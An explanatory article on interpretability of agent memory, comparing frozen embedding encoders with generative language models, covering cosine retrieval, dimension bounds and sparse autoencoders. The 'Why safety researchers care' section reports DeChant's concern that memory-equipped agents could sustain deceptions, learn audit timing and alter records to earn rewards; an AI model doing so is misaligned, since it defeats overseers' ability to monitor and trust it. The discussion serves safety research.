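# Frozen embedding encoders and generative language models as targets for interpretability

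## What do the encoder and the language model each do in an agent's memory?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running code, searching the web or writing to a user, and then responds to the results. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and in most agents the weights stay frozen afterward. An agent that must recall in June what a user said in March therefore needs a record outside the weights. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines agent memory as an external repository that links the model's frozen knowledge to a changing environment.

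Two kinds of neural network usually work on an agent's memory. An encoder turns each text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. A search over these embeddings finds the stored texts closest to the present situation. A generative model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, writes the memories and later acts on those that the search returns, though sometimes separate models do these two jobs. To explain why a memory led an agent to behave as it did, a researcher could examine the internals of either the encoder or the generative model.

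### One cycle of memory use

Suppose a user tells a household assistant that a friend, Dana, cannot eat peanuts. The memory system's writer has to turn the conversation into something worth keeping, and designs differ in how much processing the writer does. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compared three methods, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the language model. The first saves raw chunks of three conversational turns and needs no model call. The second has the model extract self-contained facts from each session, and the third compresses each session into one paragraph.

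Fact extraction requires a further step, because a new fact may repeat or contradict an old one. In mem0, a widely used open-source memory framework, the language model compares each new fact with its five nearest neighbors in the store, then decides whether to add the new fact, update or delete an old one, or do nothing. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this "manage" step as a separate stage between writing and reading.

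The encoder then embeds the text. Yuan and colleagues used text-embedding-3-small, which represents each text as 1,536 numbers. Many encoders are Transformers, like language models, and their developers train them contrastively, moving the embeddings of related texts together and those of unrelated texts apart. More recent encoders reuse the hidden states of large language models, according to *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026), so an encoder need not be small or very different from the agent's language model.

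The language model and the encoder often have clearly separate jobs. In the memory system *FlexA-Mem* (2026), one call to a language model condenses an event into a record of at most 80 words, with keywords, tags and a short description, and a small sentence encoder embeds the result. The store also keeps the original wording. The encoder has to process each stored text only once, and the code in a guide from the AI company Anthropic saves the embeddings to disk to avoid recomputing them.

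Weeks later the user asks, "What should I cook for Dana?" The agent needs a query. This may be the user's message as it stands, or keywords that a language model has drawn from it. The same encoder embeds the query, and the search compares the new vector with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity. For a query vector $q$ and a memory vector $m$,

$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

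The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. The first number loosely represents "about Dana" and the second "about cooking", and the query is (0.8, 0.6). Every vector below has length 1, so we only need to calculate the numerator of the cosine similarity.

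| Stored memory | Embedding | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Dana cannot eat peanuts | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Dana moved to Lyon in March | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| The oven runs hot | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 |

The search returns the *k* highest-scoring notes. With *k* = 1, the agent gets the note about peanuts; with *k* = 2, it also gets the one about Lyon. Yuan and colleagues set *k* to 5, while *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also ran its own tests, used 10. The two dimensions in this example are labelled for convenience, but the 1,536 entries of a real embedding have no labels, which is a large part of why anyone would want to interpret an encoder.

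Cosine similarity is the default in most deployed memory systems, according to Yuan and colleagues, but a system can combine it with other measures. The formula in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) multiplies each cosine by a weight between 0 and 1 for the importance of the memory. If the peanut note had a weight of 0.5 and the others a weight of 1, its score would drop to 0.48 and the agent would retrieve the note about Lyon instead. Yuan and colleagues also tested keyword matching, which uses no embeddings, and a hybrid search in which another generative language model, GPT-5.2, reranks the candidates from the keyword and embedding searches.

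The agent's software then pastes the highest-ranked texts into the reader's prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a code sketch that fetches five memories, lists them under the words "Relevant memories", sends the prompt to the model, and then carries out any memory commands in the reply. Engineers call the general pattern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and Anthropic describes the same sequence for searching large collections of documents.

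So the reader usually receives the sentence "Dana cannot eat peanuts" and not its embedding, (0.6, 0.8), which is used only for the search. A few designs, called latent memory, do give the reader vectors. The encoder may never process the words that the reader acts on. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* describes a set-up in which each memory pairs an earlier request with its solution. The encoder embeds only the request, and the solution is retrieved along with it.

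The language model may then propose a curry without nuts, or it may propose satay with peanut sauce despite the note in its prompt. Yuan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in an agent's answers. In a *retrieval failure*, the prompt lacked enough information, either because the search missed the right memory or because the stored text left out the detail. In a *utilization failure*, such as the satay, the prompt held at least one relevant memory and the answer was still wrong.

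Whatever the agent does next becomes material for new memories. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the agent's decisions determine what enters the store and the store shapes later decisions, so one bad write can do damage for many steps.

### What it means to interpret a network

People use "interpret" to mean at least three things. One is describing a network's representations, for example by finding which property of a text a direction in the embedding space tracks. Another is tracing the internal steps that lead from an input to an output. The most demanding is predicting what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

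In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give a demanding definition of understanding a network's decision-making. It is the ability to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behavior or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Their three steps toward this are to break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses. *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to the researcher Chris Olah, who meant something like reverse engineering, and finds that many recent works use it more loosely, for any inspection of a model's internals.

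An *interpretability target* is the network, or part of a network, that researchers want to explain. In an agent's memory, both the encoder and the language model can be targets. The encoder is a natural one because, as *IMRNNs* (2026) observes, encoders dominate modern RAG systems but users cannot tell which features of meaning produced a match. That paper proposes a more interpretable retrieval method. Mao and colleagues studied the language model, tracing internal computation in the Qwen-3 family as the models wrote, managed and read memories. They did not analyze the embedding search.

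The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one of two tools that recur in this work. Sharkey and colleagues describe how single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of input, and SAEs address this problem. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild a vector from a few active *features* out of a large dictionary, where each feature is one direction in the vector space. If training goes well, a person can read the texts that activate a feature and describe it briefly, for example as "food allergies".

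Activation patching tests whether a network's internal values affect its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as saving the internal values from one run, writing some of them over the corresponding values in a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a value copied from its run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" shifts the answer toward "Paris", that value was enough to cause the change.

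### Why safety researchers care

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) makes the fullest argument for paying attention to agent memory on safety grounds. Episodic memory is an agent's memory of particular events it took part in, and DeChant expects it to make agents both more capable and harder to oversee. An agent that remembers what it has done and reported could keep a long deception consistent. It could also retain things its user wants forgotten, or learn when safety audits tend to happen. He concedes that many of these risks have not yet appeared in deployed models.

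He proposes four design principles as a remedy. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories. Users should be able to add and delete them. The format should let users detach the memories from the rest of the system, because methods for removing information from a model's weights are still unreliable. And the agent should not be able to edit its own memories, or it might earn rewards by altering the record of what it did.

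DeChant thinks something like RAG would be the most straightforward format, and a store of texts with embeddings meets many of the requirements on the list. Anyone can open it, read it and delete a line, and none of it is stored in the weights. It does less well on editing, since the "manage" step in mem0 exists so that the language model can update and delete entries. Memories also don't all have to be readable text. DeChant distinguishes memories that people can interpret directly, such as video or plain language, from compressed ones that they can interpret only through summaries or answers to questions. He suggests applying interpretability methods to the compressed representations.

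Even someone who can read and understand every line of an agent's memory store can't tell from it which line will be retrieved for a later request or what the agent will do with that line. DeChant gives an example in which the retrieved memory is accurate and relevant, but the agent applies it dangerously. A household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from the neighbor's apartment. When someone later asks it to bake cookies, it tries to do the same, without understanding that the owner had first asked permission.

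### The argument and the objection

No single text seems to set out the whole dispute over which network to interpret, so both lists below are reconstructions. They name the source of each premise that has one.

The argument for the encoder runs as follows.

1. Memory affects an agent's behavior through what the agent retrieves and not through changes to the model's weights, as Jiang and colleagues stress.
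2. In the simplest and most widely used form of memory, again according to Jiang and colleagues, similarity between embeddings determines what the agent retrieves.
3. The encoder that produces those embeddings is small, its weights do not change, and it runs once per text. *FlexA-Mem* uses a small encoder, and *IMRNNs* assumes a frozen one.
4. A network with these properties is easier to interpret than a large model that feeds its own output back in. (The reconstruction supplies this premise, and much of the argument's weight rests on it.)
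5. Therefore the encoder is the tractable thing to interpret for anyone who wants to understand an agent's memory.

The objection begins from what the understanding is for.

1. To understand a system is to be able to predict its behavior or reach some other practical goal with it, if one extends to a whole agent the definition that Sharkey and colleagues give for a network.
2. The language model produces the behavior. In the formula that Luo and colleagues use, the action depends on the instructions, the current observation and the retrieved memory; the embedding does not appear.
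3. How an agent will use a memory is hard to foresee, as DeChant argues, even when the memory itself is clear.
4. The best memory to retrieve is the one that most improves the outcome. Jiang and colleagues make this point and treat similarity search as an approximation to it.
5. Storage, retrieval and use influence one another, according to *Learn to Memorize* (2025), so the language model also shapes what the encoder has to work on.
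6. Therefore a full understanding of the encoder may explain little of what the agent does.

Both conclusions can be true, because one is about how hard the encoder is to explain and the other is about how useful the explanation would be. In Dana's case, a researcher might fully explain the score of 0.96 and still not know whether the agent will suggest the curry or the satay.

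## Why would a small, frozen, single-pass encoder be easier to understand?

The encoder's small size, frozen weights and single pass per text each help an investigator in a different way, though some of the strongest encoders released in 2025 and 2026 are not small.

### Size

To trace a computation, a researcher follows it through every layer of the network for every token of the text. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google encoder that uses 271 million parameters for text. The encoder represents each token as 512 numbers and passes them through 24 layers, in which each token can draw on the tokens before and after it. It then averages the tokens' final numbers, applies a linear map to get 768 numbers, and scales the result to length 1. For a 20-token text, the layers' outputs total 24 × 20 × 512 = 245,760 numbers. That is far fewer than in a model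 a hundred times the size, but still too many for a person to understand by reading through them.

Experiments on a small encoder also take little compute. A researcher can delete one word from a memory, embed it again and see how far the vector moves, then repeat this for every other word in the store. A compressed version of EmbeddingGemma 2 needs only 191 megabytes of memory on a phone when it handles text alone. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) embedded about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries for one analysis.

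Many early encoders started from BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018. Its base version has about 110 million parameters. Dense Passage Retrieval, an encoder from 2020, turns each passage into 768 numbers and performs very well in searches over about 20 million passages, according to *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* by Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026).

Encoders are usually compared on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which averages scores over search, classification, clustering and other tasks. When *MMTEB* extended it to more than 250 languages in 2025, the best publicly available encoder had only 560 million parameters and beat language models with billions. Larger encoders soon took the lead. Qwen3-Embedding, a family built on the Qwen3 language models, comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Modal's *Top embedding models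 on the MTEB leaderboard* (2025) listed the largest first. NVIDIA's NV-Embed, also built on a language model with billions of parameters, had earlier set a record of 69.32 on an older, 56-task version of the benchmark.

Microsoft (2026) reported that its encoder Harrier, which has 27 billion parameters, ranked first on the multilingual benchmark on April 6, 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* reproduced the leaderboard, with encoders of 11.8 billion and 7.5 billion parameters in second and third place. Harrier has roughly 245 times as many parameters as BERT's base version.

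| Encoder | Date | Parameters | Numbers per embedding | Multilingual MTEB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Passage Retrieval | 2020 | about 110 million | 768 | – |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 2025 | 596 million | 1,024 | 64.3 |
| Harrier, smallest version | 2026 | 270 million | 640 | 66.5 |
| Harrier, middle version | 2026 | 0.6 billion | 1,024 | 69.0 |
| Harrier, largest version | 2026 | 27 billion | 5,376 | 74.3 |
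| Giga-Embeddings, largest version | August 2026 | 10 billion | 1,536 | 65.6 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2, text only | October 2026 | 271 million | 768 | 61.4 |

The table also shows that small encoders have kept improving. Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1-27b* model card lists a 270-million-parameter version that scores 66.5, above the 63.2 of the 560-million-parameter encoder that led in 2025. Microsoft trained the smaller versions partly on signals from larger models. In February 2026, Jina AI released encoders of 677 million and 239 million parameters (*jina-embeddings-v5-text-small*, 2026). Developers can therefore still choose an encoder small enough for researchers to study closely, though the smallest Harrier scores about eight points below the largest on this benchmark.

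An encoder's parameter count is an imperfect guide to how hard it is to trace. The largest encoder in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) has 10 billion parameters but uses only about 1.8 billion for any one token. It is a mixture of experts, a network that sends different tokens through different parts. A researcher who studies one memory therefore has fewer active parts to follow, but must also explain why the network routed each token as it did.

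Small encoders aren't made of simpler parts than language models either. Google built EmbeddingGemma 2 by taking a pretrained Gemma 4 language model and letting each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Jina AI started from a Qwen3 language model with 0.6 billion parameters. If such an encoder is easier to interpret than a language model of the same size, the reason must be how people use it. Being small also doesn't make an encoder easier to interpret when its weights are secret. OpenAI has not released the weights of the text-embedding-3 models, one of which Yuan and colleagues used in their memory experiments, so outside researchers can embed any text with these models but can't look inside them.

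A small network can also compute something hard to detect. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) constructs an artificial search task in which the right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Changing "insulated" to "lightweight" in a search for a waterproof jacket can therefore lead to quite different documents. A small network with one hidden layer solves the task perfectly, but the paper proves that any learning method that relies on averages over the training examples would need exponentially many examples to beat guessing. The theorem is about learning, but a researcher who studied such a network only by correlating its inputs with its outputs would probably face the same difficulty. Nobody has shown that real encoders contain functions like this.

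### Frozen weights and a changing store

Findings about a frozen encoder last because its weights don't change. If a researcher discovers in January that one direction in the embedding space tracks food allergies, the same text will still produce the same vector in June. Other researchers can also share the work, repeating each measurement and getting the same numbers.

The findings stop applying when the developer replaces the encoder. Two encoders generally place the same text at unrelated points, so a query embedded by the new one can't be compared with memories embedded by the old one. The developer has to embed the whole store again, which Schechter Vera and colleagues call backfilling, and the researcher has to redo the analysis. Even an encoder trained to imitate another may end up with its own space. EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained mostly to match the embeddings of a larger Google model,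 but its developers dropped this target in the last stage to allow an arrangement better suited to the smaller model's size.

Schechter Vera and colleagues point to methods that translate embeddings from one encoder's space into another's, even when the two encoders have embedded no texts in common. Such a translation might carry a finding about what a direction represents over to a new encoder, although the researcher would need to check it. Findings about the old encoder's internal steps would not carry over.

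Researchers also have to specify the encoder's exact configuration, because a finding about one configuration may not hold for another. Users of EmbeddingGemma 2 can keep all 768 numbers of an embedding or only 512, 256 or 128, and cutting to 128 lowers its average score on code tasks from 78.7 to 71.4. A version with weights rounded to four bits scores 76.9 on the same tasks. Each text also needs a short label in front of it, which differs for queries and stored documents, so the sentence "Dana cannot eat peanuts" has different vectors as a stored memory and as a query.

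The language model's weights are usually frozen too, so this property doesn't distinguish the encoder from it. Findings about a fixed version of either model should hold until that version is replaced. Frozen weights matter more in comparison with agents that learn by changing their weights, because an explanation of such an agent could become outdated between conversations.

In an ordinary agent, the store does keep changing. In the two-dimensional example, the note about peanuts came first with a score of 0.96. Suppose the agent now saves "Dana loves pad thai", and the encoder gives it the same vector as the query, for a score of 1. If the agent retrieves only one memory, it will now get the note about pad thai, a dish usually made with peanuts, and miss the allergy. The encoder and the peanut note's score haven't changed, so an explanation of why that note matches the query is still correct,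 but it no longer explains what the agent retrieves.

### One pass per text

A generative model often picks each token with some randomness, and each token then becomes part of its input, so an early choice can alter everything that follows. An ordinary encoder produces its vector in one pass through the layers, without making random choices or processing its own output.

This makes a kind of exhaustive check possible. Suppose the household assistant has 10,000 memories and a researcher has collected 1,000 queries. Embedding them takes 11,000 runs of the encoder. Comparing every query with every memory gives 10 million similarity scores, and with 768 numbers per embedding the comparison takes about 7.7 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The researcher then knows exactly which memories each of these queries retrieves. A generative model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens,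 by contrast, has this many possible outputs of 100 tokens:

$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 10^{470}$$

This comparison is uneven, though, because it sets the encoder's results on a fixed list of inputs against every output a generative model could produce. The encoder also has too many possible inputs to check, including about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 tokens. And a generative model doesn't have to be random. A researcher can make it always pick the most probable token and get repeatable answers to the same 1,000 requests.

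A better reason to prefer the encoder is that it processes each memory alone. If the agent has saved 10,000 memories, the encoder has only 10,000 to process. A reader that receives five of them could receive any of about $8 \times 10^{17}$ sets, and its answer may depend on how the memories in the set combine. When the agent saves one more memory, the researcher runs the encoder once and computes 1,000 new scores, while the number of possible sets grows by about $4 \times 10^{14}$.

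Some retrieval methods give up this independence to get better results. *IMRNNs* keeps the underlying encoder frozen but adds two small networks. One uses the query to adjust every stored embedding, so a memory has a different vector for each question. The other computes a transformation for each stored document, and the average of these transformations adjusts the query. Saving one new memory can therefore shift the scores of all the old ones, so a researcher can no longer check a growing store by adding one row at a time. The scores remain reproducible because the method involves no random sampling, and the researcher can inspect the adjustments, which are simple linear maps. Across seven datasets, the method improved a standard measure of ranking quality by an average of 6.35 percent.

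Some encoders built from language models write out a passage of reasoning about the query before they produce an embedding. If the model samples that passage at random, the same query can get a different vector each time. Even without random sampling, a full explanation has to cover how the model wrote the passage as well as how it embedded the result. Such an encoder is not single-pass, and most of the difficulties of interpreting a generative model apply to it.

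An agent can create the same problem without changing its encoder. When a language model rewrites the user's message into a search query, the exhaustive check covers the rewritten queries but not the rewriting. It also doesn't cover any later reranking by a language model, as in Yuan and colleagues' hybrid search. In some agents, such as SoMem, the language model also chooses the search mode. If it chooses keyword matching, the search is easy to explain, because anyone can see which words matched, but the encoder has no role in it.

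### A ranking that anyone can recompute

Two researchers who run the encoder with the same weights, query and copy of the store should get the same list of memories, ranked by score, though tiny rounding differences could swap memories with nearly equal scores. They can therefore test an explanation decisively. If someone claims that the peanut note came first because of the word "Dana", a researcher can replace the name, run the search again and see whether the note drops.

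Success is also easy to define. If a person has marked the memories that a query ought to retrieve, *recall* is the share of them that the search returned. With $S$ for the set of results and $G$ for the set of correct memories,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Scoring a search is much more mechanical than judging whether an agent gave Dana's host good advice. For example, a search that returns two of the four correct memories has a recall of 0.5.

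Large systems often use approximate search, which saves time by skipping most of the stored vectors but sometimes misses one of the nearest. A researcher can still compute the exact ranking separately and see which ones the search missed.

Recomputing a similarity score does not explain what it means. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) calls interpretability an urgent challenge for embeddings and notes that a high score could reflect the same meaning, a related topic, a paraphrase, relevance to a question, or merely shared words. The score alone does not distinguish these. It also depends on two texts at once, so standard methods that assign a share of a network's output to each input word are not enough. For example, the effect of "peanuts" in the memory depends on the query. The paper describes methods that assign shares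 to pairs of words instead, and other researchers split the score by readable features.

### What a fixed number of dimensions can return

Because the search follows a simple geometric rule, mathematicians can prove results about it that hold for every encoder, whatever its weights. The best-known recent example is in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* by Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), which asks how many dimensions an embedding needs so that, for every set of $k$ documents, some query returns exactly that set.

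Take $n$ documents with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. A query vector $u$, also of length 1, returns the set $S$ with margin $\gamma$ if every document in $S$ scores at least $2\gamma$ higher than every document outside it. The margin is there because real vectors contain noise and rounding errors, which could reverse a very small difference. If some query returns each set of $k$ documents with margin $\gamma$, then

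$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different sets of $k$ documents.

The proof is short. Take two different sets, $S$ and $T$, with a document $i$ that is only in $S$ and a document $j$ that is only in $T$. The query for $S$ has to score $i$ at least $2\gamma$ above $j$, and the query for $T$ has to do the reverse. Adding the two conditions gives

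$$(u_S - u_T) \cdot (v_i - v_j) \ge 4\gamma$$

The vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ have length 1, so their difference has length at most 2. The two query vectors must therefore lie at least $2\gamma$ apart. If we draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around each set's query vector, the balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. In $d$ dimensions, the large ball has $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ times the volume of a small one, so it can hold at most that many small balls.

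Weller and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.1$, which they consider roughly typical of real encoders. For an agent that retrieves five memories from a store of 10,000, the formula gives a minimum of 18 dimensions. The encoder in Yuan and colleagues' experiments has 1,536. For the same store, the minimum rises to 33 for sets of 10, 233 for sets of 100, and 1,354 for sets of 1,000. With 100,000 memories and sets of 1,000, it is 2,334, more than many encoders provide. The theorem rules out some ambitious uses of a single embedding, but an agent that fetches a few notes from a personal store is far from the limit.

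These are only minimum requirements. To test the best case, Weller and colleagues left out the encoder and had an optimization program adjust the query and document vectors directly until every pair of documents had a query that returned it. This took more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents, while the formula requires four. They fitted a curve to these small experiments, which suggested that 768 dimensions would be enough for at most about 1.7 million documents. That figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments and depends on the training objective. Bangachev and colleagues found that a different objective, the sigmoid loss, solved the same kind of problem in far fewer dimensions.

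The theorem depends heavily on the margin. Weller and colleagues gave a bound without one in the first version of their paper, and they acknowledge in the revised version that this bound depends only on $k$, not on the number of documents. Without a margin, $2k + 1$ dimensions are enough for a store of any size, so eleven would be enough for sets of five. But for 10,000 documents, the construction guarantees a margin of only about $5 \times 10^{-44}$, so even tiny rounding errors would destroy the ranking.

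Bangachev and colleagues also studied the other extreme, the largest margin that geometry allows, and found that a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(n/k)$ is both necessary and sufficient. Weller and colleagues emphasize that the requirement grows, while Bangachev and colleagues emphasize that it grows slowly. With $k$ fixed, going from a million documents to a billion adds only a constant amount. The slow growth seems more relevant to agent memory, where stores may grow for years while the reader's prompt has room for only a few results.

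Current encoders fail long before they reach these limits. Weller and colleagues' LIMIT test has 50,000 short profiles, each listing what one person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct profiles, drawn from a group of 46 that the test pairs in almost every combination. Leading encoders struggled to place even 20 percent of the correct profiles in their top 100 results. When the search covered only those 46 profiles, the best encoder still placed less than 60 percent of the correct ones in its top two.

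Too few dimensions can't explain the results on the smaller test, because 12 dimensions were enough when the optimization program placed the vectors directly. The task isn't hard to understand either, since the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it had the 46 profiles in its prompt. Keyword matching did nearly as well, but its score fell by almost 90 percent when the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms.

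Wikum and colleagues traced the problem to the query vectors, using 20 datasets that included LIMIT. They kept the document vectors fixed and searched, for each question, for any query vector that would rank the correct documents first. On nearly every dataset, the vectors they found achieved a recall above 95 percent, even when the documents were embedded with DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT. The encoders' own query vectors rarely exceeded 50 percent. Further training helped mostly on the questions used for training. On a set of reasoning-heavy searches, a Qwen3 encoder with 4 billion parameters had a recall of 98 percent on its training questions and 25 percent on new ones.

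Their method could help someone investigating an agent's memory. Given a store and a particular set of memories, the investigator can sometimes use it to prove that some query vector would retrieve exactly that set, for instance every note that mentions a password. This does not prove that any sentence a user might type has that vector. To find out which sentences do, if any, the investigator has to examine the encoder and its weights.

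The results also suggest that developers will keep adding to the plain single-pass encoder. If the stored vectors are good enough but the query's vector is not, an obvious remedy is to have a language model reason about the question or rewrite it before the search. That may well improve retrieval, but it adds a generative model to the part of the system that was supposed to be easy to explain.

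## Can an encoder's vectors be broken down into readable parts?

The numbers in an embedding have no labels, and a single number rarely matches a single idea. Park and colleagues tested this on SimLM, an encoder that gives each text 768 numbers. For one number at a time, they took the nine passages that activated it most and one random passage that did not, then had the language model GPT-4.1 mini pick the odd one out. It was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

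Rotating every vector in the same way leaves cosine similarity unchanged, so nothing in training ties one entry of the vector to one idea. An encoder may also represent more ideas than its vectors have entries by giving each idea its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. An SAE searches for those directions, and accuracy on the same test rose to 86 percent with the features it found.

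### Training a sparse autoencoder on embeddings

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, give a simple example. They embedded 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences with e5-large-v2, an encoder that produces 1,024 numbers per text, and trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the results. Each feature $j$ has a direction $w_j$, and the SAE processes an embedding $x$ in two steps:

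$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W^\top(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j w_j$$

Here $W$ is a matrix whose columns are the directions, and $b$ is a constant vector. The first step measures how far $x - b$ extends along each of the 12,288 directions, sets negative values to zero (the ReLU), and keeps only the $k$ largest. Shin and Kim set $k$ to 32. The second step multiplies each of the 32 directions kept by its strength $z_j$ and adds the results to rebuild the embedding.

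Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small across all the sentences, without specifying which ideas the features should represent. Because the SAE can use only 32 directions for any one sentence, directions that capture something many sentences have in common reduce the error most. Some features never become active, so Shin and Kim added a second term to the loss that trains inactive features to predict the error left by the active ones. Fewer than 1 percent of the features stayed inactive, and the trained SAE accounted for 92.6 percent of the variance in the embeddings.

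Training an SAE on embeddings takes little compute. Park and colleagues trained one with 24,576 features on the embeddings of 8.8 million passages in about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Their variant limits the average number of active features per passage in a batch to $k$, so one passage can have more active features than another.

*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) breaks each token's vector into features and then averages the features over the text. This works because many encoders also produce the embedding by averaging token vectors. The method lets a researcher see which words supplied each feature.

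### Turning features into descriptions

The features of a trained SAE have numbers but no names. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and having a language model describe what they have in common. Park and colleagues used 30 passages per feature and asked the model for at most eight words. Shin and Kim let the model reject a feature if its sentences had nothing clear in common. Their labels include "Critical Reception of Media" and "Reference to Number 21".

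Researchers then grade the features, often with another language model. The odd-one-out test measures whether the texts belong together. A *detection score* measures whether the description is accurate. A model reads the description and predicts which texts activate the feature, given an equal mix of texts that do and don't, so guessing would be right half the time. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* found SAEs on embeddings more readable than SAEs inside language models, according to its own interpretability scores.

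Some features have a clear pattern that doesn't correspond to an idea. One of Shin and Kim's features responds to the word "Ajax", whether the sentence is about the football club, the warship or the hero of the Trojan War. In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2025), a text about divorce lawyers' fees activates a feature labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", and a search for the best wide receiver in American football activates one labelled "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron". The second label seems to describe the data format used in the labelling procedure rather than anything in the texts.

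When language models both write and grade descriptions, the grades may also be too generous. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used one model, Qwen3-32B, for both jobs. Even a random direction has some texts that score highest on it, and a fluent model may find something they share. Cai and colleagues therefore included an SAE with untrained weights as a control. The features from their own method had higher detection scores than those of the untrained SAE, so the grades reflect something that training adds.

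### Splitting a similarity score

If an SAE breaks both a query and a stored text into features, it should be possible to say which features produced their similarity score. Suppose the SAE rebuilds the query's embedding as $\hat{q} = \sum_i a_i w_i$ and the stored text's as $\hat{d} = \sum_j c_j w_j$, with errors $e_q$ and $e_d$. To keep the formula short, set $b$ to zero and give every direction length 1. Multiplying out the product gives

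$$q \cdot d = \underbrace{\sum_i a_i c_i}_{\text{shared features}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i c_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)}_{\text{cross terms}} + \underbrace{\hat{q} \cdot e_d + e_q \cdot \hat{d} + e_q \cdot e_d}_{\text{reconstruction error}}$$

Listing the features that are active in both texts explains only the first sum in the score.

The omission can matter even when it is small. Return to the household assistant, with new numbers, and suppose that an SAE rebuilds its embeddings perfectly. Let $w_1$ stand for Dana, $w_2$ for cooking and $w_3$ for food allergies. The query "What should I cook for Dana?" has the embedding $q = 0.8w_1 + 0.3w_2$, and the memory "Dana cannot eat peanuts" has $d = 0.5w_1 + 0.9w_3$. The directions for cooking and food allergies overlap a little, with $w_2 \cdot w_3 = 0.2$, and the other pairs are at right angles. Then

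$$q \cdot d = (0.8 \times 0.5) + (0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.40 + 0.054 = 0.454$$

The shared feature, Dana, supplies 0.40 of the score, or 88 percent. A second memory, "Dana moved to Lyon in March", has the embedding $0.5w_1 + 0.9w_4$, where $w_4$ stands for moving house and is at right angles to the rest, and it scores 0.40. Dana is the only feature either memory shares with the query, and it contributes the same amount to both scores, so both memories get the same explanation, that they are about Dana. The note about peanuts ranks higher only because of the cross term that links cooking to food allergies, and that link is also what makes the note useful to the cook.

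A real SAE produces far more cross terms. With 32 active features in each text, there are 1,024 pairs, and at most 32 of them can match a feature with itself. Shin and Kim report that the cosine between two of their feature directions averages about 0.04 in absolute value, which they take as evidence that the features are distinct. But random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025, so the figure is weak evidence that the features represent separate ideas. The roughly thousand small products might cancel out or add up to more than a shared feature contributes.

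The constant vector $b$ also contributes. Part of its contribution is the same for every memory, but the product of $b$ with a memory's own features varies from memory to memory and can raise or lower a memory's rank regardless of the query.

A reconstruction that captures 92.6 percent of the variance can still have errors large enough to affect search results. If 7.4 percent of the variance is missing, the typical error is about 27 percent as large as the typical distance between an embedding and the average embedding, because $\sqrt{0.074} \approx 0.27$. Competing results can have very similar scores. In one of Shin and Kim's searches, the first result had a cosine of 0.8483 and the fifth had 0.8436, so a change of 0.005 in either score could reverse their order.

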